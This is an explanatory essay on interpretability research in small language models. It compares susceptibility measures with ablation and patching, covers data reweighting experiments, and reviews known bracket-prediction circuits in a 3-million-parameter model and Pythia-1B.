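A rise of 0.60 in loss multiplies the typical probability of a group token by e^(−0.6), or 0.55. The controls' loss also rises by 0.20, so a third of the rise is general damage and the specific effect is 0.40. If the test uses 200 pairs of tokens and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, the standard error is 0.11 and the effect is nearly four standard errors from zero.

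The joint effect is twice the sum of the three separate effects (0.20). This would mean that the heads partly compensate for one another, so removing them only one at a time would underestimate their role.

### What to put in place of the removed output

An ablation must replace a component's output with something. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a large sample of text. Resampling ablation uses the component's output on another text chosen at random.

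Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a head's output along one direction is about 5 on ordinary text and 6 just before a closing bracket. Later computation has adapted to the 5, and only the extra 1 carries information about brackets. Zero ablation changes the value by 6, which may cause a lot of damage unrelated to brackets. Mean ablation sets it to about 5, removing only the extra 1. Resampling might give 4.6 on one draw and 5.3 on another. The rest of the network normally receives values like these, but they carry information about the text they were drawn from, so the researcher should average the loss over several draws for each token.

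The result of an ablation also depends on which text the replacement comes from. The average over closing-bracket contexts alone would be 6, and an ablation with that value would remove nothing of interest. For a token group, the replacement should come from the contexts of the control tokens, so that the ablation removes what distinguishes the group. An effect that appears with zeros but not with the other two replacements is probably caused by giving later layers an unnatural input.

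### Patching needs paired prompts

Activation patching can show what information a head supplies, whereas ablation can show only that predictions depend on the head. In patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and have different correct continuations, copies the head's output from the first run into the second, and checks whether the prediction moves toward the first prompt's answer.

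Brackets suit patching well because "f(x" and "f[x" differ in one token, and the expected closing brackets are ")" and "]". Let D be the log probability of ")" minus that of "]". Suppose, in an invented example, that D is +3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second raises D to −1.5, that head accounts for (−1.5 + 3) / 6 = 25% of the difference.

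A closing bracket comes next in both prompts, so this pair tests only how the model chooses the type of bracket. A susceptibility cluster may instead contain closing brackets because the model detects that something needs closing. Testing that requires a different pair, such as "f(x" and "f x". The two pairs may well identify different heads.

A researcher can also make a pair of inputs by changing the indentation of one line from four spaces to eight, and see what the model predicts at the start of the next line in each.

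Prompt pairs for patching are hard to construct for word pieces. The model predicts "vel" after "wa" because both belong to "wavelength". Replacing "wa" with another piece changes the word, its meaning and the likely continuations all at once, and leaves no parallel answer to compare with "vel". Ablation can still be used on word-piece predictions, but it gives less specific information.

### The published comparison of susceptibility and ablation

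Baker and colleagues checked whether susceptibilities merely repeat what ablation measures. They took one head from each layer of their small model, 0:0 and 1:2 (layer number first), and two datasets, code from GitHub and generated mathematics problems. For every sampled token, they compared the head's susceptibility with the change in loss after zero ablation of the same head. They describe the Pearson correlation as negligible in all four combinations of head and dataset. Susceptibilities also correlate very little with the token's loss before ablation.

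One passage from the court opinions illustrates the difference for head 1:4. The head's susceptibilities are clearly positive on repeated sequences, so the induction pattern stands out. Neither the ablation differences nor the original losses follow that pattern.

Baker and colleagues conclude from the low correlation that the susceptibility signal is not redundant. But a low correlation could also mean that susceptibilities are a poor guide to whether the network uses a component for a token. If so, ranking heads by susceptibility would not help in choosing which to ablate, even if the token groups were stable and easy to interpret.

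Sampling noise is unlikely to fully explain the low correlation. Noise in one of two measurements multiplies their correlation by the square root of that measurement's reliability, which is the share of its variance not due to noise. To turn a true correlation of 0.5 into 0.05, the reliability of the susceptibilities would have to be 1%, and with that much noise the groups would not have looked the same across draws of tokens and training runs. Subtracting the average loss can't explain the low correlation either, because for a given head it shifts every token's value by the same amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

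A better explanation comes from the shape of the losses near the trained weights. Let δ be the displacement of a head's weights from their trained values. Training has brought the average loss close to a minimum, where its slope is zero, so its rise is roughly ½·δᵀHδ, where H describes the curvature. A single token's loss isn't at its own minimum, so it has a slope g as well as a curvature K:

ℓ(δ) − ℓ(0) ≈ gᵀδ + ½·δᵀKδ

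If the samples scatter symmetrically around the trained weights, the displacements δ and −δ are equally likely. The average loss rises by the same amount at both, while the slope term gᵀδ in the token's loss changes sign, so the two have zero covariance and the susceptibility depends only on the curvature. Zero ablation amounts to setting the head's output matrix to zero, which is one large displacement in one direction, so its effect on the token includes both the slope and the curvature. Two tokens with the same curvature and opposite slopes could therefore have equal susceptibilities and opposite ablation effects.

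A weak correlation between susceptibilities and ablation effects across single tokens is roughly what we would expect mathematically, at least for nearly quadratic losses, so it is little evidence about whether the network uses the head. Averages over groups are more informative. If the slopes of a group's members point in different directions, they partly cancel, and the average ablation effect then depends more on the curvature that the susceptibilities measure.

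If susceptibilities contain information about causal use, ablating the chosen heads should have a larger specific effect than ablating almost any other set. The agreement should also improve with a smaller intervention, such as multiplying a head's output by 0.9 instead of zero, because susceptibilities describe small disturbances. If they contain no such information, the chosen heads should do no better than other sets, and neither averaging nor shrinking the intervention should help.

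Ablations provide evidence of causal use for induction. An earlier ablation-based study placed five heads in the induction circuit: 1:6 and 1:7, working with 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5. These are exactly the heads with positive weights on the second principal component. Baker and colleagues found the circuit in this way in all four training runs they examined. The two heads in the correlation check, 0:0 and 1:2, are not part of this circuit. Repeating the check with 1:6 and 1:7 on induction tokens would show how well susceptibility and ablation agree when the circuit is known.

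The passage on head 1:4 gives weaker evidence, in the opposite direction. If the positive susceptibilities mean that the head makes repeated sequences harder to predict, removing it should lower the loss on them, but no such pattern appears. The head may help predict repeated tokens less than other tokens, or part of the susceptibility may come from the estimator's correction term.

### Groups spread over many heads

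The test assumes that a few components stand out, which may not be true for spaces. Baker and colleagues examined head 0:1, an outlier on GitHub code, in a sample of about 163,000 tokens, of which about 43,000 were single spaces. Its mean susceptibility on a space is −1.89, against −1.49 for 0:0, a head that is not an outlier. So the head that responds most distinctively to spaces responds only 27% more strongly than an ordinary one. This difference accounts for about 17,000 of the 60,000-point gap between the two heads' summed negative susceptibilities on this data.

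Removing head 0:1 would probably raise the loss on spaces, but so might removing almost any other first-layer head. Head 0:1 also belongs to the induction circuit, so removing it would damage predictions of repeated text too. The comparison should therefore include tokens from other groups as well as matched controls.

For a group like this, the ablation should remove heads cumulatively, starting with the best-scoring head, then the best two, and so on. The researcher plots the specific effect against the number of heads removed and compares the curve with those for several hundred random orderings. If the group's curve lies above nearly all of them after four or five heads, the ranking is informative even though no single head is essential. If all the curves look alike, the responsible parts may be pieces of weights that cut across heads, like the subcomponents in the decomposed 67-million-parameter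 model, in which case removing whole heads would be the wrong test.

### Compensation by later layers

Ablating a head changes the input to later components, which may then change their own output in a way that makes up for the loss. This effect, called self-repair, can hide the role of the ablated head. Baker and colleagues review several studies of it, including evidence from the Pythia models. They also report a doubt about the name, because an ablated network is in a state that training never produced, and the apparent repair may only be how later layers react to an unusual input.

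A researcher can estimate how much later components compensate for a removed head by running the ablation twice. In one run, the researcher removes the head but holds every later component's output at its original value. In the other, the later components respond normally. If the loss on the group rises by 0.9 in the first run and 0.4 in the second (invented numbers), later components made up for 0.5 of the damage. The researcher should measure this gap on the controls too, because if later layers compensate more for the group than for the controls, the effect specific to the group will be underestimated.

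In the 3-million-parameter model, a later layer can compensate only for the removal of a first-layer head, because the second layer is the last and its heads don't read one another's outputs. Such compensation therefore can't explain why removing 1:4, a second-layer head, left no induction pattern in the losses. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, it is a possible explanation for most null results.

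Compensation also affects susceptibilities. When the sampler disturbs one head's weights, later layers receive the head's changed output and may offset part of the change. These disturbances are much smaller than removing the head entirely, so the amount of compensation may differ between susceptibilities and ablation. This is another reason the two methods may give different results for the same head.

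### Re-weighting the training data for induction

Retraining on altered data tests a susceptibility more directly than ablation does, because a susceptibility also concerns a change in the data. Its prediction could still fail, since a susceptibility does not describe what a network does when training continues. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) also stresses this point.

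Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, worked out how to choose the data change. Let dμ be a small change in the expected values of φ for all components, and dh a small change in how much weight each token has in the data. To first order, and ignoring a constant, the table of susceptibilities χ links them:

dμ = χ·dh

To get a desired dμ, they compute dh = χ†·dμ, where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ. This is the smallest data change that produces the desired response. A change along a principal component's (PC's) pattern over model components requires a data change along that PC's pattern over tokens. To strengthen or weaken the induction circuit, they therefore re-weighted each token by its coefficient on the second PC.

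They took the 3-million-parameter model and computed the second-PC coefficient of every token in about 4,000 training steps' worth of text. Tokens with a coefficient below −2, which are mostly strong cases of induction, got a weight a in the training loss. Tokens above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between got an interpolated weight, so with a = 0 a token at −1 has half its normal weight. They trained four new models for each of a = 0, 1, 2 and 4, for up to about 20,000 steps, repeating the text as needed.

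The circuit was measured with scores that do not involve susceptibilities. The main one, the prefix-matching score, measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token.

- With a = 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. The average susceptibilities of induction tokens were about ten times smaller than in the unmodified models.
- With a = 1, the models typically had one induction head and sometimes two.
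- With a = 2 and a = 4, the circuit formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. The models with a = 4 often had three induction heads.

The second PC explained 0.98% of the variance in the first model with a = 0, compared with 2.96% in the first unmodified model. Increasing the weight a did not increase this share, which was 2.88% for a = 2 and 2.16% for a = 4, even though those circuits were stronger. A PC's share of the variance can therefore show that a structure is missing, but it is a poor measure of how strong the structure is.

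Removing induction tokens also changed the susceptibilities of word parts, word ends, numbers and left delimiters. Some of this is probably because the labels overlap. Computing the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes (runs of the model on one text sample), roughly 500 times the compute used to train the model once.

The results confirm the predicted direction on an independently measured outcome, but they don't show that susceptibilities were needed to choose the tokens. The written rule for induction would pick out many of the same tokens, and ignoring their loss would presumably also prevent the circuit from forming. The four settings do not include a mask based on that rule, or one that removes the same number of other tokens with similar frequency and loss. Comparing against these masks would show how much of the effect came from the susceptibilities.

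### Selecting between two ways to check brackets

In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet steered which algorithm a model learned. Small transformers had to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. Two rules therefore fit the training data equally well. Equal-Count accepts any string with equal numbers of each parenthesis, while Nested accepts only correctly nested strings. Accuracy on the omitted strings shows which rule a model learned, because it is near 1 for Nested, which rejects them, and near 0 for Equal-Count, which accepts them.

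The theory behind the intervention concerns how a Bayesian posterior divides its probability between two solutions. If λ_E and λ_N are the local learning coefficients of Equal-Count and Nested, and both solutions have the same loss on n samples, then

log( P(Nested) / P(Equal-Count) ) ≈ (λ_E − λ_N)·log n

With 200,000 samples, a difference of 0.5 in λ would give posterior odds of about 450 to 1. Ordinary training does not follow the posterior this closely, since training on the unmodified data produced models of both kinds. The intervention only requires that raising one solution's λ makes training less likely to reach that solution.

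Wang and Murfet computed whole-model susceptibilities for 1,024 strings in 30 models and compared the three models that best exemplified each rule. Among the strings with the largest differences, those that most raised the λ of Nested were correctly nested apart from two extra closing parentheses at the end. The strings at the other extreme were more mixed, so the researchers focused on those labeled "incorrect". These had two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and usually spent more of their length with closing parentheses ahead in the running count.

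They generated about 18,300 new strings of the first type and 19,000 of the second, and used copies of them to replace some of the incorrect strings in the 200,000-string training set. Both rules reject every added string, so the additions gave no direct evidence of which rule was right. They then trained 100 models on each version.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
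| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both shifts are in the predicted direction. With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The other intervention had a weaker effect. Its strings should have raised the λ of Equal-Count, but when the researchers measured λ in 15 models, it had fallen everywhere, most of all for Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that a change of this size is beyond the range of a linear approximation. The second intervention is therefore better evidence that susceptibilities can find influential data than that they explain its influence.

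This experiment shows that susceptibilities depend on which algorithm a network uses, at least in a toy task. It does not test token groups, because the susceptibilities were computed for whole models and whole strings, and it provides little evidence about how a language model trained on ordinary text closes brackets.

### A larger test with reward models

*Patterning in Practice* applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model that favoured long and heavily formatted answers. The method reweighted pairs of answers in the training data to change the model's losses on parts of a benchmark. Over five training runs, accuracy on the benchmark's Hard split, where style points toward the wrong answer, rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. On the Easy split, where style points toward the right answer, it fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

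The study included the kind of control that the induction experiment lacked. Re-weighting the pairs by length alone, at a comparable strength, overshot the target and did much more damage on a separate benchmark. The susceptibilities therefore contained information beyond length, the most obvious surface feature.

The worst side effect was a fall of 44.1 points on Easy questions about safety that the model should answer. The researchers traced this largely to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal, and checked the explanation by changing how they treated those pairs. This work doesn't involve heads or token clusters, so it is relevant to groups such as brackets only because it shows that susceptibility-based weights can work in a model of this size.

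### Retraining for spaces and delimiters

Wang and Murfet have already run a simple version of the test for spacing and delimiter tokens, editing the text by hand instead of computing weights from susceptibilities.

To test the spacing group, they replaced every run of spaces with a single space, and every run of spaces followed by newlines with a single newline. They retrained the small model on the edited text, then computed its susceptibilities on the original text. The spacing tokens no longer formed a distinct group in the UMAP picture and had spread toward another part of it. The retrained model had a slightly higher loss than the original model on the original text but nearly the same loss on the edited text, so retraining seems to have harmed only its handling of long runs of spaces.

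The researchers tried to create a delimiter group by replacing half of the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of 1 to 50 closing curly brackets. After retraining, the UMAP plot had a new projecting group of delimiters, ordered by how many delimiters came before each one, just as the spacing group is ordered by the number of preceding spaces. The loss on ordinary text hardly changed.

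The spacing result is stronger than the delimiter result because both models received the same text and only their training differed. The new delimiter group appeared in a picture computed on the edited text, which contains long runs of brackets that the original text lacks. The original model might also separate those tokens if given the edited text, but Wang and Murfet do not report that comparison, which would need no further training. Both results are judged by eye from UMAP pictures, and neither identifies the heads involved. The average susceptibility of numeric tokens also changed in both experiments.

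A full test for a spacing or delimiter cluster would start from the susceptibilities, as the induction experiment did. The desired change dμ would be the cluster's mean susceptibility vector minus the mean vector of its matched controls. The pseudo-inverse would then give a weight to every training token, including tokens outside the cluster whose vectors point in a similar direction.

This inversion is sensitive to sampling error for the spacing group. The pseudo-inverse divides each principal component by its singular value. In the small model, the first component carries 95.75% of the variance, while the fourth, where the spacing group begins to separate, carries only 0.33%. The inversion therefore amplifies the fourth component and its sampling error about 17 times as much as the first. *Patterning in Practice* notes that a good estimate of χ need not give a good estimate of its pseudo-inverse,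 and mentions ridge regularisation, which limits this amplification, as a remedy.

The choice of outcome also needs care. A model that receives no training signal on closing brackets will predict them badly whether or not they share a mechanism. A more informative design removes the signal for only part of the cluster:

1. Divide the cluster by context, for example into closing brackets in code and closing brackets in mathematics.
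2. Set the loss weight to 0 for the code brackets only, and leave them in the text so that the model still reads them.
3. Train four models this way, four on unmodified data and four with the weight set to 0 for an equal number of matched control tokens.
4. Compare the loss on the mathematics brackets, whose weight never changed.

If the two halves share a mechanism, the first set of models should predict the mathematics brackets less well than the third, or learn to predict them later in training. If they don't share one, the loss should stay about the same. Either result could be misleading if the model can learn the pattern equally well from half the examples, so the training text should be small enough for the missing half to matter. Spaces could be divided into indentation in code and aligned columns in plain text.

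This design doesn't require a known circuit or a score like prefix matching, which exists for induction only because researchers already understood the mechanism. It also takes less compute than the induction experiment. Training twelve small models takes about 180 million forward passes. The training tokens that belong to the cluster also need labels, but a small classifier trained on a sample of them could probably provide these without computing susceptibilities for the entire training set.

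## Brackets: the delimiter case with an independently found circuit

Closing brackets have more independent evidence than any other group except induction. Two studies used interventions to find the parts of a model that predict closing brackets, one in the 3-million-parameter model and one in Pythia-1B. Neither relied on susceptibilities, so both can be used as a partial check on the group found with them.

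### Three bracket heads in the small model

The ablation study that identified the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model also classified the remaining heads. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) replaced each head's output with its average and searched 100,000 samples of training text for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most for that head. A program then checked each token against four descriptions in turn: a repeated sequence, a bracket pattern, a common phrase with gaps in it, and a common unbroken phrase. A token counted as a bracket pattern if it closed an earlier opening bracket and everything between the two was correctly nested. Each remaining head got the label that fit the largest share of its 1,000 tokens.

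| Head | Tokens that fit a bracket pattern | What the head mostly helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1:5 | 98% | Closing brackets, quotation marks and other symbols |
| 1:3 | 43.2% | The second half of word pairs such as "neither … nor", and one style of quotation mark |
| 0:7 | 23.4% | Similar symbols to 1:5, plus double spaces and the starts of sentences |

"Bracket" here covers quotation marks, the asterisks that mark bold text, "more … than", and even a question that opens with "Why" and closes with a question mark. Only head 1:5 deals mainly with closing symbols.

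The percentages also describe only the tokens that a head's removal damaged most. They don't give the size of the damage or the share of all closing brackets that depend on the head. If every sample was a full context of 1,024 tokens, the 1,000 selected tokens were about one in 100,000 of the sampled tokens. Head 1:5 could therefore score 98% even if removing it did little harm to the average closing bracket. Testing a random sample of closing brackets and matched controls would measure that harm.

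### The third principal component

In the susceptibility table for the same model, right delimiters have strongly negative coefficients on the third principal component in both layers. Five heads, including 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, have positive weights on it. A negative coefficient multiplied by a positive weight makes the susceptibility more negative, so these heads tend to express closing brackets, just as the induction heads express repeated sequences on the second component.

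Baker and colleagues call this link less clear than the one for induction. If the five positive heads were chosen at random from the 16, they would include all three bracket heads about once in 56 tries, compared with once in 4,368 tries for the second component's exact match with the five induction heads.

The bracket result has other weaknesses. The words that 1:3 helps to predict, such as "nor", are not right delimiters, so its positive weight may have little to do with brackets. Baker and colleagues report the induction match in all four copies of the model but name bracket heads only in the first. Their separate analysis of whole-dataset susceptibilities over training does not confirm the bracket component either, since the third component there groups 0:7 with 0:2 and the two induction heads. Averaging over all tokens may hide closing brackets, however, because they make up a small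 share of most datasets.

Head 1:4 also has a positive weight on the third component, and nobody has explained why. The ablation study classified it as a head for common phrases, especially in news text, and for pairs such as "prevent … from". Baker and colleagues point out that it also helps with the slash that follows "://" in a web address, which could count as a loose kind of bracket. They suggest that the weight could instead come from the other kinds of token on this component. Recomputing the component with all right delimiters removed from the table would help decide between these explanations. If 1:4 kept its weight, brackets would not be the reason for it.

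### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues give a much more complete account of bracket prediction for strings of nested brackets. A simple algorithm solves these strings exactly using a stack. It adds each opening bracket to the top and removes the top one whenever a bracket closes. The next closing bracket must match whatever is on top. After "( [ ] {" the stack holds "(" and "{", so the only legal closing bracket is "}".

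The harder strings began with the prefix "Brackets:" and had four types of bracket, separated by spaces and nested up to 16 deep. Pythia-1B is only moderately good at this task. At 5,475 positions where a closing bracket came next, its top prediction was correct 59.5% of the time. In 77% of its errors it predicted an opening bracket, which was also legal at 89% of the positions. When the researchers compared only the four closing brackets, the correct one ranked first 86% of the time, so the model usually gets the type of bracket right.

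To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues removed each of the model's 144 components in turn. They then started from an ablated model and restored components one at a time until the model recovered 80% of the original's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. They assigned roles to 26 components using attention patterns, probes, each component's direct effect on the output, and a form of patching that changes a component's output only in the input to one later component.

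| Stage | Components | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First-layer MLP and all 8 first-layer heads | Encode the current token |
| 2 | MLPs of the next 5 layers and 3 heads | Update the stack |
| 3 | 5 heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 | Retrieve the type of bracket that needs closing |
| 4 | MLP of layer 11 | Turn that type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | MLPs of layers 13 to 15 | Shape the final prediction, mostly by opposing the correct bracket |

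(The layer numbers count from zero.)

The best evidence for the stack comes from removing the directions that encode it. Ji and colleagues used 256 strings to fit 24 directions in the residual stream that encode which of the four types occupies each of the first six places in the stack. On 384 other strings, removing these directions from the outputs of the eight second-stage components cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing five random sets of 24 directions instead left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is stronger evidence than ablating whole heads, because it identifies the information the components supply as well as the components themselves.

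The account is still incomplete, because the model also uses information outside the four named variables. Keeping only the directions for those variables (tokens, stack, position and answer) in the outputs of 24 components preserved 76.3% of the model's preference for the correct bracket. Keeping the directions selected by principal component analysis, without any interpretation, preserved 90.3%.

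The circuit also changed during training. At step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads together lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Testing the heads singly would therefore have suggested that the first layer hardly mattered. Most of this redundancy had gone by the end of training, when the two figures were 1.56 and 1.33. In layer 7, one head helped most on strings with two types of bracket at step 1,000, a second at step 3,000 and a third at the end. A comparison between susceptibilities and the circuit must therefore use weights from the same point in training.

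### Information that a model carries but does not use

A probe is a small linear model trained to predict a variable, such as nesting depth, from a network's activations. Before Pythia-1B was trained, a probe on its layer 2 already explained 86.4% of the variance in nesting depth on strings with two types of bracket, because random weights preserve enough of the input for a probe to work out how many brackets are open. Distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket was more informative, because the variance a probe could explain rose from 3.4% to 68.4% over training.

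A variable that emerges during training may still play no part in the prediction. Ji and colleagues cite *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) for the finding that trained networks can contain decodable variables that they do not use. The removal test therefore matters more than any probe. Like a probe, a match between a bracket cluster and a sparse-autoencoder feature does not show that the network uses the variable.

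Attention patterns can mislead too. *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* (Wen and colleagues, 2023) studied small bracket languages, and Ji and colleagues cite it for the finding that a transformer can solve the task without stack-like attention. The experiment on steering the training data also showed that small classifiers can learn to count brackets instead of checking how they nest.

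One of the stage 3 heads in Pythia-1B, in layer 14, attends most strongly to the matching opening bracket in only 17.6% of cases, so an analyst searching for heads that attend to the matching bracket could easily overlook it. Yet the type of that opening bracket affects the head. When Ji and colleagues replaced the part of the opening bracket's representation that attracts attention with the corresponding part from a bracket of another type, the head's average attention to that position fell from 0.183 to 0.063.

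So if no head has an obvious bracket-matching pattern, that would be weak evidence against a shared mechanism behind a susceptibility cluster of closing brackets.

### Loss geometry and causal role

Ji and colleagues next asked whether the shape of the loss around a component's weights reflects the component's causal role. They measured local learning coefficients (LLCs) and curvature, not susceptibilities, but the results are still relevant because susceptibilities approximate rates of change in LLCs.

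With the standard settings, the usual sampler moved the weights of Pythia-1B too far, by roughly three to seven times a weight's typical size. Limiting the movement to a twentieth of the typical size would have required raising γ from 100 to about 700,000, which would have left the loss with little influence on the sampling. The experiments therefore used small random displacements drawn directly, or a sampler that starts from such displacements and accepts or rejects each step according to its effect on the predictions.

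In the 3-million-parameter model, γ = 300 lets each weight vary with a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058, along directions that the data barely constrain. In Pythia-1B, a movement of 0.063 was about 2.6 times the size of a typical weight. The small model's weights may be larger, so this doesn't prove that its samples moved too far, but it would be easy to check by comparing the movement with the size of the weights.

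At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates and ablation ranked the 144 components in a similar order on the synthetic strings, but their rankings were hardly similar on brackets in natural text. In the rank correlations below, 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Measure | Synthetic strings | Brackets in natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets scored | 5,493 | 177 |
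| Accuracy of the intact model | 60.1% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy without the stack directions | 20.9% | 58.2% |
| Accuracy without the answer directions | 34.1% | 76.8% |
| Rank correlation of LLC with ablation, all components | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| The same, heads only | 0.51 | −0.18 |
| The same, all components, with equal displacement for every weight | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The result depends heavily on the choice of units, as the last row shows. In the main analysis, Ji and colleagues scaled each displacement to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When they instead displaced every weight by the same absolute amount, the agreement rose sharply, even on natural text. So the small number of natural brackets cannot fully explain the 0.16.

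The equal-displacement version is closer to the susceptibility method, which pulls all weights toward their trained values in the same way, so the 0.86 and 0.56 are somewhat encouraging for susceptibilities. But the displacements in that test had a standard deviation of 0.001, about 58 times smaller than the 0.058 that γ = 300 allows. It is unknown whether the agreement holds at the larger scale.

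The large size of the intervention explains little of the disagreement between ablation and LLCs. Ji and colleagues replaced as little as 1% of each component's output, which should have improved the agreement if size were the main cause. The correlation stayed at about 0.64 on the synthetic strings and rose only from 0.16 to 0.19 on natural text. The disagreement more likely arises because scaling a component's output tests one direction of change, while an LLC combines all of them.

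### Changes over training

They also compared geometric measures with ablation effects across the model's 154 released checkpoints. The main geometric measure was the Fisher trace, which adds up how sharply the model's predictions change along every direction of a component's weights. After they adjusted for overall loss, weight size and training step, changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating it. The association was positive for 97% of components.

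Most of the 0.51 agreement comes from all components gaining or losing importance together. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's Fisher trace with the median ablation effect across all components, the figure was 0.50. Pairing it with the ablation effect of another component chosen at random gave 0.26. The 0.51 alone therefore doesn't show that geometry tracks the role of each component.

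Two other measures were much more specific to the component. One describes how sharply predictions change when the component's output is scaled up or down, and its changes correlated at 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect. This measure is close to an ablation, so the high correlation is not surprising. The other is an LLC estimate that effectively counts how many directions the data constrain. Its correlation was 0.40 over all components but only 0.09 for the 26 in the circuit, where a match would be most useful. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by having a stronger effect along directions the data already constrain, which leaves the count unchanged.

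The susceptibility table has a similar shared trend in its first principal component. The clustering procedure removes this trend, but ranking components by raw susceptibility would not, which is another reason to subtract the matched controls first.

### One label for several ways of closing

The label "right delimiter" covers the brace that ends a block of code, the parenthesis that ends an aside, and the parenthesis after "1" in a numbered list. A stack cannot predict the last of these, because no bracket was open. The label also includes combined tokens such as ");", which close a bracket and end a statement. A single circuit for the whole label would have to do several different jobs.

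Even for a single bracket, the loss has two parts:

−log P(y) = −log P(any closing bracket) − log P(y, given a closing bracket)

Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.4 to closing brackets and 95% of that to the correct one. Its loss is 0.97, of which 0.92 comes from whether to close and 0.05 from which bracket to use. Results from Pythia-1B suggest that ordinary text resembles this example. Ji and colleagues recalculated the LLC for 18 components using only the choice among the four closing brackets. The median estimate fell to 68% of its original value on synthetic strings and to 0.06% on natural text.

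Because susceptibilities use the whole loss, a cluster of closing brackets in ordinary text probably reflects how the model predicts that a bracket will close, much more than how it predicts which type of bracket it will be. The stack circuit was found on strings where both predictions are difficult, so it may account for only part of such a cluster.

The circuit partly carries over to natural text. Removing the stack directions, which came entirely from synthetic strings, lowered accuracy on natural brackets from 83.6% to 58.2%. The heads differ more between the two settings than the MLPs do. Over 12 checkpoints, the median correlation between ablation-effect rankings on synthetic and natural brackets was 0.27 for heads and 0.81 for MLPs. Replacing the output of the first-layer heads with its average at each position reduced the preference for the correct bracket by 3.9% on synthetic strings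 and 12.8% on natural text, so their output depends more on the particular input in natural text.

Most likely, a common set of MLPs receives information from different heads in different kinds of text. If so, the clusters should be narrower than the label, and the Pythia-14M clusters are. They separate closing parentheses after multiple-choice letters from closing braces in code, and they also separate opening parentheses by use. Failing to find one set of heads for all right delimiters would therefore be weak evidence against the narrower clusters.

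### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have compared susceptibilities with this circuit in the same model. The six models that Gordon and colleagues clustered do not include Pythia-1B, but the cost of adding it should be modest. Baker and colleagues paid about $13 per head for Pythia-1.4B, and at that rate the 144 components of Pythia-1B would cost roughly $1,900.

The experiment could run as follows.

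1. Collect several thousand closing brackets of each kind: nested brackets in code, parentheses in prose, list labels with no opening bracket, and the synthetic strings. Include versions with and without a leading space.
2. Compute their susceptibility vectors twice, once with the published sampler settings and once with displacements small enough to preserve the model's predictions.
3. Cluster them together with other tokens, and check whether the kinds of bracket separate.
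4. For each cluster, rank the components by mean susceptibility minus that of matched controls, and compare the top of the ranking with the 26 circuit components.
5. Remove the stack directions from the second-stage components, and measure how much the loss rises on each cluster and its controls.

For step 2, very small displacements allow a shortcut. Let H be the curvature of the average loss and K the curvature of the loss on one token, both restricted to one component. If the displacements are Gaussian with standard deviation r, the trained weights are close to a minimum of the average loss, and both losses are roughly quadratic, the susceptibility is

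χ ≈ −½·r⁴·tr( H(K − H) )

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is negative when the token's loss curves more sharply than average along the directions where the average loss is also steep. Researchers can estimate the trace from a few random directions without running a long chain for every component, which would avoid the problem of samplers that move too far. The price is that such small displacements hardly depend on the posterior at all, so this version tests the geometry close to the trained weights and leaves open whether the full method adds anything.

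Random choice is too weak a baseline for the ranking in step 4. If the top 26 components were chosen at random from the 144, they would include 4.7 circuit components on average, and ten or more only about 0.5% of the time. But ten of the 16 MLPs are in the circuit, compared with 16 of the 128 heads, so a score that ranked all the MLPs first and then ten random heads would find about 11. Half of the circuit's heads are in the first layer, so a score that favoured early layers would also do well. The evaluation should rank heads and MLPs separately and compare each head with others in its layer.

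Another technique from Ji and colleagues could show which information a susceptibility depends on. They perturbed weights and kept only the part of the resulting change in a component's output that lies along chosen directions. For the layer 14 head, keeping the three directions that distinguish the closing brackets gave 0.668 times the full effect on the synthetic predictions, against about 0.03 for random sets of 94 directions. On natural text the ratio was only 0.049. The same filter could be used to calculate susceptibilities, by computing each token's loss from the filtered output. If keeping only the stack directions preserved most of the size of a cluster's susceptibilities, but not of its controls', the cluster would be responding to the same variable that the circuit uses.

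Step 5 would be the most informative, because it can fail even if the ranking succeeds. Removing the stack should do the most damage to clusters of nested brackets and little to list labels. If it damaged every cluster of closing brackets equally, including the list labels, the clusters would separate tokens that the circuit handles the same way. If it damaged only some of the nested clusters, the others might depend on a second mechanism, and their attribution graphs would be a sensible place to look for it.

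## Word pieces, spaces and line breaks: the nearest known mechanisms

Nobody appears to have published a circuit for word pieces, spaces, line breaks or formatting marks in any model with published susceptibilities, but for most of these groups researchers have found a mechanism for a related task in another model. How much these mechanisms help depends on how closely the two tasks match.

### A response shared by every head

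The first principal component (PC) separates word endings from word starts and spaces. It has almost the same weight on every head of the 3-million-parameter model and accounts for over 95% of the variance in each layer. Baker and colleagues interpret it as word segmentation, a problem infants also face early in learning a language.

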